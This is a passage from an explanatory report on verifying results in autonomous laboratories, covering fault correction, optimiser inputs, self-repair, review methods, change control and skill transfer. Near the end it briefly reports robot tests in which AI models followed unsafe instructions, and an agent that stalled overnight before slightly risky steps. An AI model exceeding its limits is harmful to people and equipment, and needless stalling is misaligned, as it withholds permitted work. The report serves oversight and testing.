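| Highest above +0.5 °C, but at most +1.5 °C | 34 | Released | Too warm for the acceptance limit |
| All from −1.5 to +0.5 °C | 156 | Released | Within the limit |
| Lowest from −2.5 °C to just below −1.5 °C, none above +0.5 °C | 8 | Held as too cold | Within the limit |
| Lowest below −2.5 °C | 2 | Held as too cold | Still too cold |

The 34 warm runs no longer support the claim that the liquid stayed within 2.0 °C of the set point. Their corrected peaks are between 1.5 and 2.5 °C above the set point, so the check returns "unknown". The staff can restrict each result to the temperature the liquid actually reached, or repeat the run. For the 156 runs, they correct the temperature but keep the measured yield, because the thermometer error didn't change the amount of dye in the vial.

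Assuming the full error for every run is cautious for the 34 warm runs but not for the eight cold ones. If the thermometer was still accurate on the day of a cold run, the liquid was too cold. Before releasing any of the eight, the staff need evidence that the drift had already begun, such as a reference recipe from the same day. The 156 runs pass provided that the error was always between zero and 1.0 °C.

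Regular checks would have shortened the affected period. Without them, as Kramer points out, the instrument could have drifted as early as the day it came back from its previous calibration or as late as the day before it left for the next one.

FDA is stricter about some equipment. If reference solutions show that a chromatograph isn't working properly, the company should use none of the data from the suspect period. This makes sense for a fault that comes and goes, because a correction requires a steady error. The dye laboratory should therefore compare its thermometer with a reference at several temperatures, since an error of 1.0 °C at 60 °C could be 1.5 °C at 80 °C.

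The fault may also have affected results indirectly. If the staff used the thermometer to calibrate another sensor, they also have to trace that sensor's results. The optimiser may have chosen some later recipes because of wrong temperatures, but those runs are still usable if their own conditions held. If the staff have claimed that one recipe is best, they have to recalculate that result from the corrected data.

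ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to notify customers and recall work where necessary. US companies must send FDA a field alert within three working days if a distributed batch of some approved drugs fails a specification. The dye laboratory has no such deadline, but it should send anyone who used the yields a list of the affected runs, the old and new values, and the reason for the change.

### What the optimiser should receive

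The optimiser also used these results, so it needs corrected data. The right input depends on what went wrong:

| What happened | What the optimiser receives |
|---|---|
| The measurement failed and gave no information about the recipe | No value, and permission to try the recipe again |
| The recipe itself failed | A record that the recipe doesn't work |
| The yield is sound, but the conditions differed from the plan | The yield with the conditions the run actually reached |
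| The yield is less certain than usual | The yield with a larger error |

If a recipe fails because of its own settings, leaving it out discards useful information. *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy* (2026) describes a system that grows thin films and tries to minimise a number calculated from the light they transmit. When growth failed because the settings were far from the best ones, the system recorded the worst value measured so far as the result. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) calls this floor padding. Floor padding steers the search away from bad settings without an invented penalty, such as the 180° that misled the RAISE campaign.

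Floor padding would still have been wrong for RAISE's shifted backlight, because the liquid did not cause the failure. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* also recommends building known limits and impossible recipes into the search as hard constraints, and learning uncertain limits from the results. According to *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, an optimiser without a model of which recipes are feasible wastes runs on formulations that separate or clog the dispenser.

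When the staff know what conditions a run reached, it is usually better to enter those conditions than to exclude the run. Suppose the corrected log for one of the 156 runs shows that the liquid was at 61.0 °C instead of the intended 60 °C. The optimiser can use the run's yield as a good measurement at 61.0 °C.

When the conditions behind a result are uncertain, it makes sense to assign the result a larger error. Statistical models commonly weight each result by 1/σ², where σ is the error expressed as a standard deviation, so doubling the error cuts the weight to a quarter. If one run of a recipe gives 70% with an error of 1 point and another gives 75% with an error of 2 points, the weighted average is 71%.

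Giving each run a larger error bar doesn't work for an error that many runs share. If the staff did this for the 34 warm runs but left their temperatures uncorrected, the optimiser would treat the errors as independent and average them away. Its yield estimates would then have small uncertainties but be assigned to the wrong temperatures.

In the dye laboratory, staff must override the restriction on a result before it can go to the optimiser. The software should then refit the model to all the data, because the original values have already influenced the model.

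### Falling back to a weaker guarantee

A system can also have a planned response to a departure. An ordinary assume-guarantee contract, such as the heater's, does not include one, because it guarantees nothing once its assumption fails.

*Contract-Driven Runtime Adaptation* (2024), by Kang, Ganlath and colleagues, adds a third element to the contract, the weakening operator ω. It specifies how much weaker the guarantee may become when the assumption fails by a given amount:

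ω(d_A) = d_G

If the surroundings violate the assumption by at most d_A, the system may miss its original guarantee by at most d_G.

The paper's example is a car that automatically follows another. Its software assumes that sensor data arrive within 100 milliseconds, and guarantees that the car will keep returning to within 20 metres of the car ahead while staying at least three seconds from a collision. If the delay rises to 500 milliseconds, it exceeds the assumed limit by 400 milliseconds, which is the value of d_A. The software calculates that the car needs 2 metres more, so it aims for a gap of 22 metres and keeps the three-second margin. When the delay ends, it returns to the original guarantee.

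In simulations with several sensor delays, the car had one collision and one near-collision without adaptation, and avoided both with it. But the software failed to find a solution more often as the delay grew, and it then went back to the original gap, so the protection was least reliable at the long delays where it was most needed.

The heater's contract assumes a room of at least 18 °C, but the dye laboratory could define a weaker guarantee for colder rooms. Suppose tests show that the heater keeps the liquid within 3.0 °C of the set point when the room is between 14 and 18 °C. In the contract's terms, ω(4 °C) = 1.0 °C. If the yield still changes by 0.5 points per degree, the allowance for temperature rises from 1 point to 1.5, and the laboratory reports yields to within 5.5 points. The software applies this wider figure while the room is in that range and returns to 5 points when the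 room warms up.

The staff have to test the weaker guarantee before they use it. Their trial covered only 2.0 °C on either side of the set point, so they would need new runs at 3.0 °C. They have no evidence below 14 °C, so the software should hold back the yield there instead of reverting to the original claim.

### When a system may repair itself

Automatic recovery can keep a campaign running overnight, but the system has to show that the repair worked. Anthropic's announcement of its Model Hardware Standard, a specification that lets AI agents operate instruments, gives an example from QuEra, which builds quantum computers. An AI agent developed a controller that recovers a laser's exact frequency 99.3% of the time without human intervention.

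The original account, QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), explains what this percentage covers. After a disturbance, the laser can settle at a wrong frequency and stay there, which looks like recovery. The agent, Anthropic's Claude, wrote and tested a recovery program on a test system while engineers set the agent's scope, reviewed its steps and decided what counted as proof. The finished program follows fixed rules and runs without an AI model. It succeeded in 695 of 700 trials, with 100 trials for each of seven kinds of disturbance.

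The program reports success only if one signal confirms that the laser is stable and a separate measurement shows the right wavelength. It did not report success in any of the five failures. The laser jumped to a wrong frequency on its own 43 times during the project, and the system recovered every time. An older, handwritten script had worked 58% of the time, according to noze.

Other laboratories should copy the separate wavelength measurement, because a cleared alarm does not show that the sample and the measurement are sound. *AI for Science in Space* also calls for checks on the state of both.

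Getting the equipment working again also doesn't save the interrupted run. QuEra notes that a laser fault during a long calculation can corrupt the result beyond what error correction can repair. Similarly, if the dye laboratory's heater stops for five minutes and restarts, the next run may be fine, but there is still a decision to make about the current run's result.

Some attempted repairs make the problem worse. At the drug company Genentech, an agent using the same standard got an error caused by bubbles in a protein solution. Its retry in the same well stirred the liquid and made more bubbles, and researchers had to tell it to use a clean well and mix less. *LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark of robot failures in chemistry laboratories, argues that recovery in irreversible procedures needs to account for risk rather than proceed by trial and error. Yang and colleagues also warn that without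 a clear policy on when to retry or abort, a fault can end the experiment or lead to an unsafe "best-effort" continuation.

The dye laboratory could let its software resume after a fault if four conditions hold:

- The staff have tested the recovery for that kind of fault.
- The recovery uses only reversible steps within the declared limits.
- An independent measurement confirms that it worked.
- The same fault has not already occurred that day.

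The software could then reconnect a thermometer and resume once its reading agrees with a second thermometer, but it could not change a calibration file or add reagent to make up for a dose the pipette may have missed.

Asking for human approval can delay experiments. noze reports that QuEra's agent often stopped before actions it considered slightly risky, so some experiments waited all night. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) recommends combining automatic fault detection and recovery with human intervention. Staff can reduce these delays by approving tested recoveries in advance and keeping someone on call for other cases.

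### When the departure is the discovery

A fault can take an experiment to conditions nobody would have chosen, so a laboratory that discards every affected result might lose something important. Suppose a run with a set point of 60 °C gives a yield of 82%, the best of the campaign, and the staff then find that the liquid was at 64 °C. The run doesn't support a claim about the yield at 60 °C, but it is a good reason to investigate 64 °C.

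The staff should write a new declaration with a set point of 64 °C, and decide beforehand how many repeats to do and what yield would confirm the result. The original run gave them the idea, so it shouldn't count as a confirmation. Extreme results tend to shrink when repeated. If 200 runs all had the same true yield and their measured yields had a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest would typically be about 2.7 points above the average.

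Similarly, once a drug company has rejected a batch, FDA sets no limit on further testing to find out why it failed. The limit on retests applies while the company is still deciding whether the batch passes.

If the repeats at 64 °C give ordinary yields, the original result may have been chance, or it may have depended on something the staff didn't control, such as an impurity in one bottle of reagent. They can test for an impurity effect by using the same bottle again, if any reagent is left. If they can't repeat the run, they can still report the 82% yield as a single observation, stating the temperature the run reached and which conditions are unknown.

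## Reviewing, extending and transferring an envelope

Journal reviewers and customers didn't choose the dye laboratory's limits and can't watch its runs. To decide whether to believe its yields, they can read the evidence for each limit, replay a recorded run, inject faults, submit blind samples, and ask another laboratory to repeat the work. These checks are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, and the later ones usually cover more of the physical experiment and cost more.

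### Reading the evidence

For each limit, the reviewer should find the experiment behind it and compare its conditions with the range in the envelope. The dye laboratory's temperature limit of 2.0 °C depends on the yield changing by 0.5 points per degree. The staff measured this with one recipe at 60 °C, but the envelope covers set points from 40 to 80 °C. If the yield changed by 1.5 points per degree at 75 °C, a 2.0 °C error there would shift the yield by 3 points, and the staff allow only 1. A reviewer can find this gap without entering the laboratory, and the staff can close it with a few more runs.

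The envelope's history is also worth reading. If the staff loosened a limit the day after that limit held back their best result, they need to explain why. A campaign in which every run passed every check is also a little suspicious, because the checks may be unable to fail any run.

A reviewer who reads the documentation can find missing evidence or evidence that fits the claim poorly, but can't confirm from reading alone that the staff did the experiments properly or that the equipment still behaves as it did when the experiments were done.

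### Replaying a recorded run

To replay a run, the reviewer needs its raw data, its calibration files and the same version of the software. If the replayed output differs from the original, the cause may be an edited file, a missing input or an override that nobody recorded. If a language model proposed the recipe, the reviewer should replay the recorded proposal, since asking the model again may produce a different one.

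A replay can't recover data that the laboratory discarded. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, points out that nobody can re-examine signals that an instrument filtered out or summarised. If the dye laboratory stored only one-minute average temperatures, no replay could reveal a spike of a few seconds.

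Even an exact match doesn't prove that the result is true, because the replay starts from the same record as the original calculation. If the software reports a yield of 70% but a by-product caused a tenth of the absorbance, the true yield is 63%, and every replay will still give 70%. Replay can help with verification (checking that a workflow was built and executed correctly) but not with validation (checking that its result matches physical reality), a distinction made by Ferreira da Silva and colleagues.

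The reviewer can also test the software by altering a copy of the record. If a run at 60 °C passed with a peak of 61.2 °C, changing that peak to 61.8 °C should change the result to "unknown". If the run still passes, the software isn't applying the limit.

### Injecting faults

Altering a log tests the software, but a physical fault also tests the sensors and the equipment's response. As with the MADS-CPS fault tests, the result covers only the faults that somebody thought of, so the reviewer should choose some without telling the people who run the laboratory. For example, the reviewer could fit a thermometer that reads 4 °C low and count the runs until someone notices. At a set point of 80 °C, that thermometer would let the liquid reach 84 °C, one degree below the danger point, so a safety officer should approve the chosen faults first.

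Fault tests can also show how far a system overshoots its limit. Bai and colleagues simulated a robot finger pressing against an obstructed drawer, with software that requests a stop when the force changes by 3 newtons. The force still reached 7.0 newtons, compared with 20.1 after one second without the protection. It rose by about 20 newtons a second, and the software took about 0.15 seconds to detect the contact and another 0.2 to stop the robot, which accounts for the 7 newtons. A real robot may be stiffer or slower to stop, so the staff would have to measure its overshoot.

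The reviewer should also ask the AI agent to exceed the envelope's limits. Bai and colleagues cite tests on real robots in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions. Because the agent may comply, the gate outside the model has to block the command.

### Blind samples

A blind sample has a value that the reviewer knows and the laboratory doesn't. The reviewer could add known amounts of dye to the usual mixture and give the vials ordinary run numbers, so neither the staff nor an agent can give them special care.

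Some of the samples should be ones the laboratory ought to refuse, such as cloudy samples or samples with a coloured by-product. If the laboratory is given ten bad samples and withholds a yield for all of them, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the laboratory would catch at least 74% of such samples (0.05^(1/10)). To support a figure of 90% with the same confidence, the laboratory would have to catch 29 out of 29.

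A ready-made solution bypasses the heater and most of the pipetting. To test those, the reviewer can make the dye elsewhere, measure its yield by chromatography, and then submit the recipe blind. Both tests cover only the kinds of sample the reviewer included and the state of the equipment at the time.

### Repeating the work in another laboratory

A second laboratory brings its own heater, thermometer, reagents and habits, so it can expose a condition that the first laboratory never listed. To judge whether two results agree, the reviewer can divide their difference by their combined uncertainty:

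E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the results, and U₁ and U₂ are their uncertainties at 95% confidence. Organisers of interlaboratory tests commonly use this kind of score and accept values up to 1. If the laboratories report 70% and 64%, each with an uncertainty of 5 points, E is 6/7.07, or 0.85, and the results are compatible. If the second result were 61%, E would be 1.27, which is above the limit.

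If another laboratory got a different yield from the dye laboratory's, that would suggest that the yield depends on something missing from the list. It wouldn't refute the original result, because the dye laboratory's envelope doesn't extend to yields at other laboratories. The laboratories could then exchange vials. If both instruments give the same reading for the same vial, the difference probably arose while making the dye.

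Two laboratories can also agree on a wrong result. If both calculate the yield from absorbance, the same by-product can distort both measurements, so the second laboratory should use chromatography where it can.

### What to test again after a change

An envelope describes the laboratory as it was when the staff collected the evidence. After a change, they have to find out which evidence depended on the old part:

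| Change | What it can affect | Tests before releasing more yields |
|---|---|---|
| New absorbance instrument | Calibration, stray light, guard bands, yield model | Repeat the calibration, measure the error near 1.50, and compare both instruments on the same vials |
| New reagent supplier | Impurities, by-products, ageing | Run the same recipes with old and new reagents in random order, check some by chromatography, and repeat the age test |
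| New version of the yield model | Size of its errors, range of familiar inputs | Test it on runs kept out of its training, then recalculate the leverage limit and prediction intervals |
| New version of the agent that proposes recipes | Which parts of the envelope the runs come from | Repeat the permission tests and check whether its recipes stay in well-tested regions |
| New site | Room temperature, air pressure, power supply, staff routines | Recalibrate the instruments, then repeat the robustness trial and the reference recipe |

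*Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components* proposes using recorded dependencies to find the "revalidation frontier", meaning the contracts, monitors, tests and components that need checking after a change. Schuler warns that a new model can accept the same inputs and return the same kind of output but make different errors. A dependency list that covers only file formats would miss this difference. The proposal is a doctoral research plan, and Schuler has not yet built the tool or measured how many faults it would miss.

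The number of runs needed depends on the smallest change that would matter. Suppose the dye laboratory will combine results from two reagent suppliers only if their average yields differ by less than 1 point, and single runs have a standard deviation of 1 point. With three runs for each supplier, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 2.3 points either side of the measured value. Finding "no significant difference" would then be weak evidence that the suppliers are equivalent, because the real difference could be 2 points. With 20 runs each and a measured difference of 0.3 points, the interval is −0.3 to 0.9, which is within the 1-point limit.

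The staff should test more when later checks are unlikely to catch a mistake. They should also avoid making several changes at once. If they change the supplier and the instrument in the same week, they may not be able to tell which change shifted the yield.

Extending an envelope also means rechecking the conditions that the staff didn't intend to change. Suppose they want to raise the upper absorbance limit from 1.50 to 2.00 because a new instrument has only 0.02% stray light and reads just 0.4% low at 2.00. Even at 80 °C, the dye stays dissolved only up to an absorbance of 1.50, so darker samples would be cloudy, and the new instrument doesn't widen the envelope unless the robot dilutes them.

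### Approving changes in advance

Regulators have had to decide how much an organisation may change without seeking approval again. Medical device makers generally must file a new submission with the FDA for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review planned changes along with the device, so the maker can then introduce them without another submission.

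FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan for an AI device into three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol has to include acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from several other sites. FDA's current version, from August 2025, keeps the three parts.

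Testing laboratories face a similar problem with accreditation, in which an outside body confirms that a laboratory is competent to do particular tests. Under a fixed scope, the body assesses each new or modified test before the laboratory can report it as accredited. Under a flexible scope, the body assesses the laboratory's process for developing and validating tests, and the laboratory can then add tests within agreed boundaries. The association of European accreditation bodies sets the rules its members must follow if they offer a flexible scope (EA, 2023).

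| | Change control plan | Flexible scope |
|---|---|---|
| What the outside body approves | Specific changes to one device | A laboratory's ability to develop and validate tests within boundaries |
| What happens at each change | The maker follows the approved protocol | The laboratory validates the new test, authorises it and adds it to a list |
| What falls outside | Significant changes that the plan doesn't cover, which probably need a new submission | A new field or an undeclared site, which the accreditation body has to deal with first |
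| What happens if validation fails | Introducing the change anyway would be a deviation, and FDA may take legal action | The laboratory can't issue accredited reports for that test and must find the cause |

Neither arrangement lets anyone skip validation. INAB's *Flexible scope of accreditation for ISO 17025 and ISO 15189 testing laboratories*, the Irish policy, states this. EA tells accreditation bodies to examine cases in which a laboratory used its flexibility, and allows them to reduce or withdraw that flexibility.

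A change control plan suits changes that the staff can foresee. The dye laboratory's plan might allow retraining the yield model on new runs, with the same three wavelengths as inputs, if the retrained model's error is at most 3 points in each of 59 fresh runs. If the error is larger in any run, the old model stays in use. A flexible scope works better for experiments nobody can list in advance, but it relies on a validation process that has already worked for other tests. A new autonomous laboratory should probably start with a change control plan.

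Both sets of rules are still developing. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on change plans for all medical devices as a priority. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for regulators that want to adopt change plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on regulating devices that use generative AI. The Dutch accreditation council, RvA (2025), published a policy on flexible scopes based on EA's rules. It covers testing but not calibration under ISO/IEC 17025.

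Few companies have used the FDA option so far. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that, in a study covering 2023 to 2025, most makers of AI devices had no such plan.

### Self-Building Labs and the problem of transfer

Another laboratory can copy an envelope's claim, list of conditions and checking software, but must collect much of the evidence again. Suppose a second dye laboratory opens 1,600 metres above sea level. Air pressure there is almost a fifth lower, so solvents boil at lower temperatures, and a recipe that worked at 80 °C may lose solvent. Air pressure isn't on the first laboratory's list because it never varied enough to matter. Differences in equipment add to the work. NIST calls the lack of a standardised ecosystem for autonomous materials laboratories a major obstacle to industrial adoption, and is developing standards for samples,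 instrument control, data and algorithms.

Bai and colleagues' *Self-Building Labs*, first posted in October 2026, addresses part of this problem. Their system identifies which operations an experiment needs, develops the missing ones in simulation and on real robots, and stores the successful ones as skills. Each skill is a script with fixed actions, sensor conditions and recovery steps. If the conditions no longer hold, the script returns control to the AI agent.

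The main physical demonstration produced cadmium sulfide quantum dots, semiconductor crystals a few nanometres across that glow under ultraviolet light. The system designed a plate of 48 mixtures, with two wells for each. It wrote a pipetting program of 236 commands and tested it in a simulator. The control software then rejected any altered version. A robot arm moved and sealed the plate in 19 stages, and a plate reader kept it at 60 °C for eight hours. People prepared the stock solutions, filled the source plate, supplied the initial information and approved the plan.

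Wells at pH 10 glowed most strongly at 560 nanometres, and the brightest well's spectrum changed as expected if quantum dots were growing. This shows that the system could develop the operations it needed and combine them into a complete experiment.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the chemistry. It used only one plate, so the paired wells can't show how results vary between plates or days. All the pH 10 wells were in the bottom two rows, so the layout can't separate the effect of pH from that of position. And pH 10 was the highest value tested, so the best value may be higher still.

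The experiment also didn't test whether a stored skill works in another laboratory. Bai and colleagues write that changed equipment or layouts require new validation, and that another laboratory would need local checks. Their project site lists as future work a test of whether reusing skills saves engineering effort.

Work on a liquid chromatography instrument shows why local checks matter. The robot first tried to pull the sample drawer open with magnets, but they let go too early in physical trials, so the agent switched to hooking a finger behind the front panel. The plate fits its holder with as little as 0.19 mm to spare on each side. People had also attached a custom magnetic fixture to the drawer beforehand, and the stored skill may not work on the same model of instrument without it.

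The paper includes a good test of a smaller extension. On a separate flow-chemistry platform, the agent calibrated a model of how liquid moves through the tubes, then predicted the timing of runs it hadn't used for calibration. The predictions were within 1.4 seconds of all 12 measured travel times, which were 5 to 10 minutes long. The test used one solvent in one apparatus with the lamp off, so it supports extending the envelope only to new pump settings under those conditions.

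### The Oak Ridge roadmap

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues argue in their July 2026 roadmap that AI systems can now generate candidate discoveries faster than people can verify them. One of their main examples is the A-Lab's correction, where the difficulty was checking the products. They don't measure the two rates, but the dye laboratory has the same imbalance, since its software can propose a recipe in seconds and the staff need chromatography to check the yield.

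The roadmap treats the run as the natural unit of reproducibility. An outsider should be able to trace each result back to what the agent planned, which tools, data and models it used, what people approved and how the run scored in each evaluation. This suits agents that may choose differently each time, because the record shows what happened in a run even if nobody can make the agent repeat it. The roadmap also recommends checking high-consequence actions against independent measurements that the agent doesn't control.

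It proposes four new milestones for trust and governance over two years:

| Milestone | Aim | Target |
|---|---|---|
| M15 | Verification and validation throughout an experiment | Year 1 |
| M16 | A benchmark for reproducibility and efficiency | Year 1 |
| M17 | Screening where digital designs become physical experiments | Year 1 |
| M18 | Agent identity and governance across institutions | Year 2 |

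These targets are ambitious. On the roadmap's provisional scorecard, six of the 14 earlier milestones are partly achieved, seven are open, one has been reframed and none is fully achieved. The new milestones also lack a numerical test for completion, so people could reasonably disagree about whether M15 has been met.

### Objections to envelopes

One objection is that verification takes too many runs. The dye laboratory used 12 runs on its robustness trial and needs another 59 to test the whole envelope. Running a reference recipe after every 12 runs of a 230-run campaign adds 19 more, for a total of 90. That is too many for a laboratory that only wants a few promising recipes to test by hand, which could reasonably settle for a calibration and a few reference runs. But 71 of the 90 runs also serve later campaigns until something they depend on changes. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend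 that benchmarks report the overhead of verification, which would help laboratories judge whether it is worthwhile.

Envelopes can also slow exploration, because the most interesting recipe may lie outside the tested range. The staff could set aside 20 runs for recipes outside the scope of validity but inside the safety envelope, and label the results as exploratory. If a recipe looks promising, they can extend the envelope and repeat the run. The guard bands will still block some good runs. The roadmap's principle is to match an agent's autonomy to the cost, risk and reversibility of its actions, and to increase it as evidence of reliability accumulates. A cheap, harmless dye run can therefore have more freedom than a run that uses up a rare sample.

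The hardest objection to answer is that a long list of passed checks gives false comfort about factors nobody listed. Publishing the unchecked assumptions beside each result helps only with factors somebody has thought of. The staff can look for others by sending a random one in 20 of their released samples for chromatography, which means ten samples in a campaign with 200 released yields. If an unlisted factor spoils 20% of the yields, the chance of finding at least one bad result among the ten is 89%. If it spoils 2%, the chance is only 18%, so the staff should use a second method to check any yield that an important decision depends on.
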